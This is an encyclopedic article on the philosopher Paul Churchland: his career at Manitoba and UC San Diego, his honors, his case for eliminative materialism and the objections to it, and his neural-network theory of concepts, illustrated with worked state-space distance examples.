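# Paul Churchland: academic career and main works

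## Education, academic posts and honors

Paul Montgomery Churchland (born October 21, 1942, in Vancouver) is a Canadian philosopher of mind and of science. He is the most prominent defender of eliminative materialism, the thesis that our everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs and desires is a false theory that a finished neuroscience will replace. He also developed a theory of knowledge that starts from networks of neurons, whereas most philosophers start from sentences and the logical relations between them. He taught at the University of Manitoba from 1969 to 1984 and at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) from then until he retired in 2010. His wife, the philosopher Patricia Smith Churchland, was his colleague in both departments.

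### From engineering to philosophy

*Two Heads* (MacFarquhar, 2007), a *New Yorker* profile based on long conversations with Churchland and his wife, gives the fullest account of his early years. His father started a boat-works company in Vancouver and later taught science at a local high school, and the family had a woodworking and metal shop in the basement. Churchland built things there, hoped to build flying saucers later, and decided to become an aerodynamical engineer. He remembers concluding at eleven or twelve, after talking with friends about God and the soul, that thinking was probably "just electricity".

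Churchland began at the University of British Columbia with courses in mathematics and physics. In the summer after his first year, he made friends who could argue skilfully about the existence of God, and he could not keep up. He did not know the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the concept of God alone. He decided to take philosophy classes when he went back, and he finished his BA in 1964. His teachers trained him in ordinary language philosophy, then dominant in the English-speaking world, which treats many philosophical problems as confusions about how people use words. By the time he graduated, he had begun to feel that it did not suit him.

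Physics had a lasting influence on Paul Churchland. Patricia Churchland (2024) recalls in her memoir, *Patricia Smith Churchland*, that when they met he was unusual in approaching philosophical questions through the history of science, particularly physics. Robert Heinlein's science-fiction novel *Orphans of the Sky* also stayed with him. Its hero discovers that the Ship he took for the whole universe is a vessel travelling through a much larger one. Churchland told MacFarquhar that he still takes the story as a warning that even an argument that looks airtight may be completely wrong, and that the truth may lie somewhere he has not thought to look.

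### Pittsburgh and Wilfrid Sellars

He then attended graduate school at the University of Pittsburgh, where the department was strong in the philosophy of science. His dissertation adviser was Wilfrid Sellars, a major American philosopher who had moved there from Yale in 1963. Churchland received his PhD in 1969 with the dissertation "Persons and P-Predicates". The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson used the term "P-predicates" for descriptions that fit only persons, such as "is in pain" or "believes that it will rain", as opposed to those that also fit material bodies, such as "weighs eighty kilos". The title suggests that the dissertation dealt with the vocabulary Churchland later questioned.

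Churchland took from Sellars an account of where the vocabulary of beliefs and desires comes from. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", which he delivered in London in 1956, Sellars rejected the common view that people know their own beliefs and desires at first hand and assume that others have something similar. He asked his audience to imagine a community whose members can talk about public objects, and about what people say and do, but have no words for inner thoughts. They are puzzled that their neighbors often act intelligently while saying nothing. A genius among them, whom Sellars named Jones, suggests that inner episodes something like spoken sentences lie behind this silent behavior, and that these episodes cause both what people say and what they do.

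Like talk of molecules, Jones's proposal is a theory that posits unobserved things to explain observed ones. Jones teaches his neighbors to apply it to one another, and then to themselves. With practice, they come to report their own thoughts without first checking how they have been behaving. Sellars did not offer this as history. But if the story is even coherent, the ease with which people report their thoughts does not prove that they got the concept of a thought by looking inward, since it could just as well be a trained skill in using a theory.

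Philosophers now call this theory folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by mental states such as beliefs, desires and fears. MacFarquhar gives two of its simpler principles, that someone who is hungry will try to find something to eat and that someone who believes a situation is dangerous will try to get away. In Sellars's view, even principles that look this obvious are part of a theory, because they are assumptions that people have built up over time, must learn, and use to predict what others will do.

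Churchland concluded that if folk psychology is a theory, it can be wrong, as other confident common-sense beliefs have been. People once thought it obvious that the earth is flat, and that a hand caught in a door hurts at the point of contact, when in fact no one feels anything until a signal reaches the brain. According to MacFarquhar, he mainly had errors of classification in mind. A science of the brain might group beliefs about cheese with the fear of cheese and a craving for dairy, rather than with beliefs about life after death. "Belief" would then be a poor category, much as "fire" was when it covered burning wood, the sun and fireflies.

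It is hard to tell how much of this was in the 1969 dissertation. MacFarquhar presents it as the dissertation's argument, but she was writing almost forty years later, after he had spent those years refining it, and she doesn't separate what he wrote as a student from what he came to think about the brain. Patricia Churchland also traces the idea to his time at Pittsburgh and adds that Sellars encouraged it, though she cites Paul's 1989 book for it. It is safe to conclude that he had the central inference, from "theory" to "possibly false", by the end of the 1960s, and that the neuroscience came later.

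Sellars himself did not draw the conclusion in this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* describes his central project as reconciling two "images" of human beings. In the manifest image, people are persons who perceive, know and deliberate. The scientific image, which natural science is gradually developing, has no obvious room for meanings and values. Churchland, his student, was prepared to let the scientific image correct the manifest one, perhaps beyond recognition.

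Keeley (2005), in the *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Churchland, argues that Norwood Russell Hanson and Paul Feyerabend, as well as Sellars, influenced eliminative materialism. Hanson had argued that what a scientist sees depends on what the scientist already believes. Churchland left Pittsburgh with a strong version of that view, in which people cannot help perceiving the world through their ideas about it, so there is no plain observation that could settle disputes. Feyerabend had argued in the early 1960s that a materialist need not preserve the everyday vocabulary of mind. Given these influences, eliminative materialism looks more like a combination of ideas already in print, which Churchland pressed harder than others had, than an entirely new idea.

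The *Guide to the Wilfrid S. Sellars Papers, 1899-1990*, by the archivists George and Lugar, lists Churchland among the students of Sellars who became prominent philosophers, along with Robert Brandom, John McDowell, Richard Rorty and Bas van Fraassen. Their views differ too much for them to be usefully called a school. Van Fraassen, for example, went on to deny that science gives us reason to believe in the unobservable things it posits. Churchland thinks it does, and he later co-edited a volume of essays on that dispute.

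### Toronto and Manitoba

According to his wife Patricia Churchland's memoir, he got a post at the University of Toronto after Pittsburgh awarded him his doctorate, "rather a feather in his cap at the time". When she finished her own degree at Oxford, Toronto told him that it could not possibly hire her, because she was a woman and the department already had one. Jack Bailey, an old friend from Pittsburgh, then helped them both get jobs at the University of Manitoba, in Winnipeg. Summaries of his career usually leave out Toronto and go straight from the doctorate to Manitoba in 1969, as MacFarquhar does.

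The order of events is credible, but the dates are close together. Churchland's doctorate, Patricia's Oxford degree, their marriage and the start at Manitoba all fall in 1969. Either he was at Toronto for only a few months, or he started teaching there before he formally had his doctorate, as many doctoral students did. The second seems likelier, since he was on Toronto's staff when the question of hiring Patricia came up. Either way, the Toronto post explains why a student of Sellars with good prospects went to Winnipeg, which the shorter biographies don't explain: Manitoba would hire both him and Patricia.

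He stayed at Manitoba for fifteen years and became a full professor in 1979. The distance from the main centers of the profession suited him, and he developed his own version of what he had learned at Pittsburgh. MacFarquhar writes that Manitoba did not keep close track of anyone's publications, and that the couple felt free for the first time to pursue whatever they liked. The chronology partly supports her, since he was working on his first book in 1974 and it appeared only in 1979, ten years after his doctorate. A department that measured output every year might have pushed him toward safer articles. Patricia Churchland describes the university as serious enough to have some terrific faculty but not so serious as to be self-important. She was thankful not to be at Toronto, where she thinks people would have frowned on her studying brain anatomy among the medical students. Her account concerns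 her own case more than his, but he followed her into that work and probably would not have turned to the brain as early otherwise.

Philosophers elsewhere, however, often found the couple's ideas silly or even repugnant. MacFarquhar reports that the two got into the habit of thinking of themselves as isolated in a hostile world, and continued to do so after the hostility had ended.

The word "neurophilosophy" also began in Winnipeg, as a joke. Patricia Churchland writes that she had begun to call herself a neurophilosopher by the time she was dissecting human brains. The name stuck, and in 1986 "Neurophilosophy" became the title of her first book. The word means using the findings of brain science to work on philosophical questions about mind and knowledge. Many philosophers and computer scientists at the time thought instead that the mind was a kind of software, which could be understood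 without studying the hardware. Paul Churchland adopted the word and used it in the title of his 2007 book.

During the Manitoba period the couple also spent a year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but the records conflict on the date. Patricia Churchland's memoir gives 1978–79, while a listing by the Institute has her there in 1982–83. She wrote the memoir more than four decades later, and at least one of its dates is badly wrong. It dates her published criticism of Roger Penrose's quantum theory of consciousness to 1983, although Penrose did not put forward the version she describes until the 1990s. Still, she places the Princeton year before she began to think about writing a book in the early 1980s, and people tend to remember the order of events better than their dates. There may have been two visits. If there was only one, the Institute's listing deserves more trust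 because it is the host's own record.

### San Diego

The move to California began with Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had turned from genetics to the study of consciousness. Crick met Patricia Churchland at a conference in the early 1980s. Paul later told MacFarquhar that Crick was amazed to find a philosopher who shared all his prejudices. Crick invited Patricia, and then Paul, to the Salk Institute near the UCSD campus, where they stayed for five days.

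UCSD Philosophy Department History (2011) describes an ambitious effort during the 1980s to build up the philosophy of science and the philosophy of mind, and calls it arguably the biggest development since the department's founding. The department hired the Churchlands as part of this effort, and Philip Kitcher, Patricia Kitcher and Stephen Stich followed soon after.

Churchland joined UCSD in 1984, according to both his farewell piece for the department newsletter, *A Retrospective on 26 Years at UCSD* (Churchland, 2010), and his wife's memoir. UCSD Philosophy Department History's *Chronology* lists the couple only from 1985–86, but its compiler dated every appointment by when the job title first appeared in the university's printed catalog, and catalogs lag behind appointments. They can also list people early. The *Chronology* has the philosopher Clark Glymour as a professor in 1995–96,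 although the university had announced that he would start in July 1996. It is sensible to allow for an error of a year either way in any date based on the catalog alone.

Churchland chaired the department from 1987 to 1990, according to the UCSD Philosophy Department History. The catalog is consistent with these dates, listing him as chair from 1987–88 and his successor, Robert Pippin, from 1990–91. Some summaries start his term in 1986. The Department History and the chronology come from the same website and probably draw on the same catalogs, so they are not independent sources, but no better evidence supports 1986. Churchland remembered the job as "an (almost) unalloyed pleasure".

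Churchland enjoyed UCSD largely because the campus was expanding and new programs were easy to start. He took part in creating an interdisciplinary doctoral program in cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists, philosophers and others, and a full department in the same field. The UCSD Department of Cognitive Science's *dept history* dates the decision to create the department to 1986 and describes it as the first of its kind in the world. Churchland says only that the philosophers "were lucky to participate", which is probably a fair description of his role, since the interdisciplinary program draws on a dozen departments. He later taught in the new department as well as in his own.

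He had a larger role in the second program, Science Studies, which trains doctoral students in the history, philosophy and sociology of science together. He names himself as one of four philosophers who founded it, with Gerald Doppelt, Sandra Mitchell and Philip Kitcher, alongside colleagues in history and sociology, and he says the success of cognitive science inspired them. The UCSD Philosophy Department History dates the program's founding to 1986–87. This is hard to reconcile with his list of founders, because Mitchell first appears on the faculty in 1989–90. Perhaps the program existed in some form for a few years before it took doctoral students, or perhaps he counted a later colleague among the founders in his retrospective, a short, cheerful piece that he did not write as a record.

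In the 1990s the campus had budget trouble, several senior philosophers retired, and Stich and the Kitchers left for the East. The Churchlands stayed, and a second wave of hiring rebuilt the department after Patricia became chair. Paul writes that their research flourished as never before in these years.

### The Valtz Family Chair

Churchland did not yet hold the Valtz Family Chair in Philosophy when he moved to San Diego in 1984, though short biographies often imply that he did. UC San Diego (2020) made the same mistake when it announced his election to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, stating that he had held the chair "from 1984 to 2010".

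Paul Churchland cannot have taken up the Valtz Family Chair in 1984, because it did not exist yet. It began with a gift of $250,000 from Robert and Marie-Claire Valtz, who had lived in La Jolla while she was a graduate student in psychology. In its press release about the gift, UC San Diego quoted Churchland expressing his thanks as chairperson of the philosophy department, so the gift dates from his time in that post, in the late 1980s. The chair then had no holder for some time. In a release of May 10, 1996, *Renowned PH Will Join UCSD as First Holder of Valtz Family Chair*, the university announced Glymour's appointment from July 1 of that year. Churchland first appears as Valtz professor in the 2005–06 catalog, and the department's history dates his appointment to 2005. He had been at UCSD for about two decades by then, and he held the chair for roughly the last five years before he retired.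 Richard Arneson, a colleague in moral and political philosophy, took it over in 2011.

### Retirement and honors

Both Churchlands retired at the end of the 2009–10 academic year and became emeritus professors. Churchland told the newsletter's readers that the two would continue their research, keep a joint office for as long as the department could spare one, and "haunt" the Friday colloquiums. According to the department's farewell, they would split their time between San Diego and a second home on Bowen Island, British Columbia. In 2020 UC San Diego described him as an affiliate of its Institute for Neural Computation, which studies how brains and artificial systems process information. In August 2026 his profile page on the university's website still listed him as Emeritus Professor of Philosophy.

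Churchland served as president of the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association, the main body of academic philosophers in the United States. He gave his presidential address at its seventy-sixth annual meeting in 2002. Patricia Churchland had given hers in 1993.

Biographical notes in his books also list research fellowships from the Mellon Foundation, the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, the Canada Council and the Institute for Advanced Study. The newsletter mentions only "numerous awards" for the couple. The Canada Council money mentioned in the memoir was separate from his fellowship and supported his wife's book.

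Churchland was elected to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, one of the country's oldest honorary societies, in 2020, when he was 77 and ten years into retirement. The Academy had elected his wife in 2003. Its entry for him, *Paul M. Churchland*, highlights two works from his Manitoba years: his first book, published in 1979, and a 1981 article on eliminative materialism. It summarizes the article's conclusion as "no one really has beliefs, desires, and other propositional attitudes at all". A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a statement, such as believing that it will rain. MacFarquhar had described his early view much more mildly. She wrote that he was not claiming that beliefs did not exist, only that English speakers were unlikely to have hit on the right categories centuries before anyone had studied the brain.

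## The Manitoba writings: the argument that beliefs and desires may not exist

Churchland's first book, *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979), approaches the mind through perception. Its second chapter, *The plasticity of perception*, argues that perceiving something means using concepts to pick up information that our sensations already carry. Children acquire those concepts largely by learning to talk, so they learn from other people to perceive the world as everyone else does. Churchland concluded that children could have learned to perceive it differently, and that adults still could. Two years later he applied much the same idea to beliefs and desires.

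### Learning to perceive

Churchland's main example is temperature. Most people can feel that a room is warm. According to Mandik's *The Introspectibility of Brain States as Such* (2006), Churchland held that someone who knew enough physics could feel instead that the average kinetic energy of the air molecules is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The sensation would be the same, but a different concept would come to mind, without any inference. Churchland therefore distinguished two senses in which a sensation can be "of" something. In the objective sense, a sensation is of heat if it normally occurs only when heat is present. In the subjective sense, it is of heat if the person normally responds to it by judging, without inference, that something is hot. Better concepts let people use more of the information that their sensations carry in the objective sense.

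In a thought experiment in the same chapter about the meaning of words such as "hot", Churchland imagined people whose eyes respond only to far-infrared radiation, so that hot things look whitish to them and cold things look dark. They feel no warmth or cold through the skin. They speak English, except that they have no color words, and their children learn "hot", "warm" and "cold" by looking. Carrillo Canán and Vásquez Recinos (2006), in *Qualia and Meaning*, set out the argument he built on this case. If "hot" got its meaning from the sensation that prompts it, these people's word "hot" would mean "white", and when they said that a warm thing will warm a cooler one, they would mean that a pale thing will whiten a darker one. That would be false, and so would nearly everything else they say about temperature. Yet they judge temperatures as accurately as anyone. Churchland concluded that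 their "hot" means hot, and that a word gets its meaning from the network of beliefs in which people use it.

Carrillo Canán and Vásquez Recinos object that the sensation supplies at least part of the meaning. A chilly person who says "come close to me because you are warm" wants to feel warm. The infrared people could say it only for some further purpose, such as avoiding death from hypothermia. But this difference seems to lie in what the speakers want, not in what they mean by "warm".

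Churchland treated introspection as the same skill as perception, applied to a different object. He compared it to an ammeter, an instrument whose needle shows the strength of an electric current. When someone flips a switch, a second dial, marked in units of magnetic field, drops into place behind the needle. The needle now measures the field inside the instrument, which is what moves the needle, and the ammeter is in what Churchland called "introspective mode". The second dial may be marked wrongly, and the concepts that people apply to their own inner states may be wrong too, so introspection is as fallible as sight. It can also improve. Churchland thought that a person who knew enough physiology could come to recognize "pins and needles" directly as nerve endings short of oxygen. Many philosophers of consciousness disagree, because they think that anyone who tries to attend to the experience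 of seeing a tree finds only the tree. Mandik considers their view the weaker of the two.

### The dispute with Fodor

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology who held that people think in an inner code much like a language, attacked the claim about perception in 1984. He relied on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. Fodor inferred that the early stages of perception run in "modules" that a person's beliefs cannot influence. If so, scientists with rival theories would still share a body of observations.

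In *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (1988), Churchland answered that assumptions built into everyone are still assumptions, and that Fodor had described "a universal dogmatism", not neutrality. He also denied that the modules are sealed off from the rest of the mind. People who wear lenses that turn the visual world upside down adapt in about a week, and are briefly disoriented again when they take them off. Trained musicians hear chords and structure that other listeners miss. He added that changing how things look takes long practice, and that nobody had claimed merely adopting a belief would do it.

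For his last point, Churchland imagined a community that believes in caloric, a fluid that early theorists of heat thought flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. When its members touch a simmering kettle, they judge at once that it has a high caloric pressure. Their judgment is as spontaneous as "this is hot", yet it rests on a false theory. Their sensations may be exactly like everyone else's, so the point does not depend on how plastic the senses are.

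Fodor (1988) answered each of these points in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*. He argued that the brain must be able to recalibrate the link between eye and hand because bodies grow, and that people use this ability to adapt to the lenses. Experimental subjects hardly adapt if someone wheels them around and they cannot act on what they see. Fodor argued that Churchland needed a case in which learning physics changes what a person sees, and that he had none. On caloric, Fodor replied that theories change how people describe their experiences but not the experiences themselves.

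Fodor had the stronger argument about the senses. Churchland's examples show that practice changes perception, but they don't show that a theory does. *Two Types of Theories* (1995) similarly criticizes Churchland for not properly separating high-level theories from the low-level ones that people acquire through training. But the case against beliefs and desires requires only the point about caloric, not the claim that theories change perception, and Fodor granted that some descriptions of experience change with theory. "I believe it will rain" is also a description, and it could rest on a false theory even if everyone's inner experience were the same.

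The 1979 book also defended scientific realism, a position on unobservable things that van Fraassen rejects. Churchland and C. A. Hooker later edited *Images of Science* (1985), a collection of essays on this dispute that includes a reply by van Fraassen.

### The 1981 article

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, began from Sellars's idea that folk psychology is a theory, and added an argument from its form. To explain or predict what people do, one needs at least rough laws about them, and the laws of folk psychology look much like those of physics:

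- If x has a mass of m, and a net force of f acts on x, then x accelerates at f/m.
- If x believes that p, and x believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion or distraction, x believes that q.

The first law holds for all numbers and uses the arithmetical relations between them, while the second holds for all propositions and uses their logical relations. Many philosophers had thought that propositional attitudes were unlike anything physical because they are directed at propositions. Churchland replied that this is no stranger than a mass being "directed at" a number of kilograms.

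If folk psychology is a theory, the traditional positions on mind and body become predictions about its future. Identity theorists expect it to reduce smoothly to neuroscience, just as temperature turned out to be molecular motion. Dualists expect no reduction because they think the mind is not physical. Functionalists also expect none, because they define a mental state by what it does, and many different materials could do the same job. Eliminative materialists expect none because they think the theory is too wrong to survive.

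Churchland brought three charges against folk psychology. The first is that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, creative imagination, memory, differences in intelligence, or how someone catches a fly ball on the run. Learning is especially hard for it to explain, because it treats learning as storing and manipulating propositional attitudes, and a child has to learn how to do that in the first place. The second charge is that folk psychology has stagnated. People once applied it to all of nature, and took the wind to be angry and the moon jealous. They now apply it only to human beings and the higher animals, and even there they explain behavior hardly better than Sophocles did. The third charge, which he thought the most serious, is that folk psychology is isolated from the sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience increasingly fit together into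 one account of human beings, in which beliefs and desires have no visible place. He compared folk psychology to alchemy at the time when modern chemistry was taking shape.

Churchland concluded that folk psychology is "a serious candidate for outright elimination", and that the evidence so far supported nothing stronger. The American Academy's summary overstates this by presenting it as established that nobody really has beliefs. MacFarquhar's version understates it by treating "belief" as merely a poor category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* compares such categories to "weed", a word that botany has no use for although weeds exist, and does not count the view that "belief" is one of them as eliminative materialism. In 1981 Churchland was suggesting the more drastic possibility that beliefs, like the alchemists' spirits, might turn out not to exist.

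In his first footnote, Churchland cites earlier versions of the idea in articles by Feyerabend (1963) and Richard Rorty (1965). Feyerabend argued that everyday mental notions are essentially non-physical, so any materialist must conclude that nothing corresponds to them. Rorty wrote both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. As William Lycan and George Pappas pointed out in 1972, these claims are inconsistent, since whatever is identical with a brain process exists. Churchland avoided this inconsistency by treating elimination as an alternative to reduction. He also applied the idea to beliefs and desires instead of sensations, which had occupied materialists in the 1960s.

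Much of the article attacks functionalism, then the most popular theory of mind. Functionalists could answer the charge of isolation by saying that beliefs belong to a more abstract level than neurons, so no one should expect to find them in neuroscience. Churchland imagined an alchemist arguing in the same way that "ensouled by mercury" names a functional state, which any material has if it shines, melts when heated and so on, and that the details of atomic chemistry are therefore irrelevant. The same defense could save phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The comparison shows that the functionalist defense would protect a false theory as well as a true one. It does not show that folk psychology is false, and a functionalist can reply that people can predict far more with beliefs than alchemists could with spirits.

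The article ends with speculation about life without folk psychology. In the strangest scenario, engineers link people's brains the way the corpus callosum, a bundle of some 200 million nerve fibers, links the two halves of one brain. Churchland estimated that the corpus callosum can carry at least 200 million bits a second, while spoken English carries fewer than 500. People with such links might give up language altogether and would understand one another without attributing beliefs. Churchland admitted that these scenarios lacked "actual substance" and wanted only to make the loss of folk psychology conceivable. He worked out a detailed alternative to beliefs only after moving to San Diego.

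### Objections and replies

The best-known objection is that eliminative materialism refutes itself. Sincerely asserting something expresses a belief, so if there are no beliefs, the assertion that there are none is meaningless. Churchland replied with a parallel that he credited to Patricia Churchland. A seventeenth-century defender of vital spirit, the substance that supposedly made living things alive, meets an opponent who denies that it exists. The defender answers that without vital spirit the opponent would be dead, and the opponent's words would mean nothing. The defender has assumed the theory in dispute, and so has anyone who assumes that assertion requires belief.

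This reply answers the charge of contradiction, but eliminativists must still explain what people do when they assert something, if they are not expressing beliefs. Paul Boghossian pressed this objection in 1990, arguing that the reasons for denying content to beliefs count equally against the content of sentences, so the eliminativist could not call folk psychology "false". Michael Devitt and Georges Rey answered that eliminativists could reject the theory of meaning behind this argument, although the difficulty of finding another makes eliminativism less plausible.

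Two other critics, Terence Horgan and James Woodward, argued in 1985 that a theory can leave a great deal unexplained without being false. Churchland had partly conceded this, writing that the failures "do not (yet) show" folk psychology to be false, only superficial. The fly ball is a poor example in any case, because few people would explain the catch by the fielder's beliefs. Horgan and Woodward also denied that folk psychology had stagnated, arguing that it has inspired productive research in scientific psychology.

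Fodor defended folk psychology by arguing that it predicts behavior extremely well, and that the best explanation of its success is that people really do have beliefs and desires. Churchland called this success "remarkable" but replied that a familiar theory often looks more successful than it is, because its users overlook its failures and stretch it to fit. He noted that alchemists got their results more from craft skill than from their theory. The comparison holds only if people also predict one another mainly by skill, which Churchland did not show.

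Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman proposed simulation theory, which became an objection to Churchland's first premise, that people understand minds by using a theory. On their account, someone who wants to predict what another person will do imagines being in that person's position, reasons from pretend beliefs and desires, and sees what they would decide. This requires no theory of the mind, so there is no theory to be false. Both sides cite studies of children. Gordon thought simulation explained why three-year-olds tend to credit others with their own knowledge, while Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued that children's understanding of minds passes through stages like those of a developing theory.

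According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eliminative materialism can survive even if simulation theory is right, because people still have a concept of belief and it could turn out that nothing in the brain comes close to fitting it. This defense preserves the thesis but weakens Churchland's argument for it, because explaining too little and failing to progress are faults in a theory. If folk psychology is not a theory, only the charge of isolation remains.

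Stephen Stich, who had made his own case against belief in 1983, later raised a problem for both sides. Physicists completely changed their theory of light but still held that light exists, whereas modern accounts of mental disorder dropped demons altogether. Stich argued that no principled rule settles how wrong a theory must be before the things it posits count as unreal. If he is right, philosophers could still disagree, even after neuroscience was complete, about whether it had eliminated beliefs or only corrected the common view of them.

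### The standing of the thesis

Lycan writes that nobody holds eliminative materialism about beliefs "without qualification", and that the Churchlands and others have endorsed it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet. That fits Churchland's wording in 1981. He did not retreat from the view, and he reaffirmed his commitment to it in *Demons Get Out!*, an interview in *Collapse* from shortly before his 2007 book came out.

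The Winter 2023 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia judges that the general charges made against folk psychology in 1981 have not much weakened its intuitive appeal. It also reports the complaint that the thesis is premature because it relies on a science of the mind that does not yet exist. But philosophers no longer dismiss the thesis as quickly as C. D. Broad did in 1925. Fodor wrote that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species", and the threat helped prompt several attempts to explain in purely physical terms how a belief can be about something. Philosophers have also applied eliminativism to new subjects. Keith Frankish and other "illusionists" deny that experiences have the felt qualities that introspection seems to reveal, and like Churchland they rely on the fallibility of introspection.

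Churchland presented these arguments to students in his textbook *Matter and Consciousness* (1984), which covers behaviorism, materialism and functionalism as well as his own view. He published a revised and expanded edition in 1988. UC San Diego lists translations into Italian, Korean, Chinese, French, Portuguese and Spanish between 1991 and 2001. Editors of introductory anthologies also reprinted parts of the book, including its section on eliminative materialism. The 1981 article itself had been reprinted about twenty times by 2005.

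## The San Diego books: a theory of knowledge based on neural networks

After moving to San Diego, Churchland set out his alternative to beliefs in three books. *A Neurocomputational Perspective* appeared in 1989, *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* in 1995 and *Plato's Camera* in 2012. He based the alternative on artificial neural networks, computing systems of simple linked units that learn by changing the strength of their links. In this theory, a person's knowledge consists of the strengths of the connections between neurons and the patterns of activity those connections make possible.

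According to *Brainwork*, McCauley's (2013) review of the 1989 book, Churchland relaxed his eliminativism at several points and seemed to accept that felt sensory qualities are identical with brain states. He also no longer wanted to abolish normative epistemology, the study of how people ought to form their views, but wanted the sciences of the brain to transform it.

### Activation vectors and concepts

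At any moment each unit in a group is active to some degree, and the list of those degrees is the group's activation vector. With three units, each possible vector is a point in a three-dimensional space, with one dimension for each unit. This space is called the group's state space. A large group of neurons has a state space with far more dimensions, but distances in it are measured in the same way.

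Suppose that a small network has learned to tell dogs from birds in photographs, and that its middle layer has three units whose activity runs from 0 to 10. Four photographs might produce these vectors:

| Photograph | Activation vector | Distance to spaniel | Distance to husky | Distance to robin | Distance to crow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | (9, 1, 2) | 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| Husky | (8, 3, 4) | 3.0 | 0 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
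| Robin | (2, 5, 6) | 9.0 | 6.6 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Crow | (2, 9, 6) | 11.4 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 0 |

The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each unit. The spaniel and the husky differ by 1, 2 and 2, so their distance is the square root of 9, or 3. The dogs lie close together, and so do the birds. The midpoint of the dogs is (8.5, 2, 3) and that of the birds is (2, 7, 6). Churchland called such central points prototypes. A new photograph that produces (7, 3, 2) lies 2.1 from the dog prototype and 7.5 from the bird prototype, so it counts as a dog. A real network classifies the photograph without calculating these distances. Its connections to the output layer divide the space in two, and the new point falls on the dogs' side.

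For Churchland, the concept of a dog is the whole region around the dog prototype, with typical dogs near the middle and odd ones near the edge. Training creates such regions. Before training, the connection strengths are random, and the photographs produce points scattered across the space. As training changes the strengths, the same photographs begin to produce two separate clusters. In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, a collection of essays, Churchland (2007) used this to explain why people judge two members of one category to be more alike than a member and an outsider, even when the sensory differences are equal. He also used it to answer Plato's question of how people can have an idea of a perfect example when they have met only imperfect ones. A wide enough sample of imperfect cases fixes the region, which has a center even if no real case falls there.

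### What trained networks learn

One of Churchland's main examples in 1989 was a network that Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski had trained to distinguish the sonar echo of a metal cylinder, standing in for a mine, from that of a similarly shaped rock. According to *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the notes published with their data, the network had 60 input units (each for the energy in one frequency band), two output units, and up to 24 units between them. There were 208 echoes, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from rocks. Gorman and Sejnowski trained the network on half of them by backpropagation, which adjusts every connection to reduce the error at the output. They went through the training set 300 times, then tested the network on the other half.

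With 12 middle units, the network correctly classified an average of 90.4% of the new echoes over ten runs. With no middle layer, it classified 73.1% correctly. Three trained listeners scored between 88% and 97%, though they may have used information in the raw sound that the network never received.

The example mattered to Churchland because nobody had given the network a rule for recognizing mines. It is less clear how much the reshaping of state space contributed. A simple program that matched each new echo to the most similar known one, using the raw numbers, was right 82.7% of the time. When Gorman and Sejnowski divided the echoes at random, without balancing the angles from which they came, the network with 12 middle units scored only 84.7%. Much of the difference between rocks and mines was evidently already in the data before any learning.

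Garrison Cottrell's face network gave Churchland better evidence about what a learned concept is like. It had 4,096 inputs, one for each point of a 64-by-64 image, and 80 middle units. When Cottrell put a gray band across the eyes in a photograph of a woman called Mary, covering a fifth of the image, the network still identified her, and its middle layer represented her whole face, eyes included. Each middle unit responded most strongly to a blurred pattern that covered the entire image, and none stood for eyes or noses. The network could recognize faces without any concept of a nose, contrary to Locke and Hume's view that people build complex ideas out of simple ones. Churchland noted that children also learn to pick out faces before noses, and dogs before spaniels.

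### The dispute with Fodor and Lepore

Fodor criticized Churchland again in 1992, this time with Ernest Lepore. They objected that if a concept is a region of someone's state space, two people can share it only if they have the same space. But people differ in how many neurons they have and how those neurons are connected, and a given dimension may respond to quite different things in two brains. No two people would then have the same concept of a dog, and it would be hard even to say that their concepts were similar.

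Churchland's 1998 reply was to compare the distances between points and ignore the dimensions. Suppose a second network has four middle units and produces these distances for the same photographs: spaniel to husky 3.0, spaniel to robin 9.0, husky to robin 6.5, spaniel to crow 12.3, husky to crow 10.0 and robin to crow 5.0. For each pair, one divides the difference between the two networks' distances by their sum. For the robin and the crow that is 1/9, or 0.11. The average over all six pairs is about 0.04, and subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity of 0.96. In symbols, where AB and A′B′ are corresponding distances:

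similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

If every distance in one network is exactly twice the corresponding distance in the other, the formula gives only 0.67, even though the two arrangements have the same shape. Aarre Laakso and Cottrell avoided this problem by using a measure based on the rank order of the distances. They trained about two dozen networks to classify colors, with different numbers of middle units and different encodings of the colors, and the networks still arrived at similar arrangements of the colors. This answers the objection that systems with different state spaces cannot have similar concepts, at least for small networks that learn one task from the same examples. People learn from different examples, so the result does not show how similar their concepts are.

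Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that Churchland had measured the similarity of brain states, not of meanings. Evan Tiffany objected more specifically that comparing the distances requires knowing which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other, and that Churchland had paired the points by the colors that caused them. His account therefore depended on the outside world, although it was supposed to depend only on what is inside the head.

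Churchland answered Tiffany by showing how to pair the points without labels. He treated each set of points as a solid, aligned the longest edges of the two solids, and turned one solid until its corners were as close as possible to those of the other. If the solids are irregular and similar enough, there will be only one best fit. He replied to Fodor and Lepore with the example of the street map in a car's navigation system. The map represents the city because its layout matches that of the streets. The satellite link lets the driver use the map, but the map would still represent the city if the link failed.

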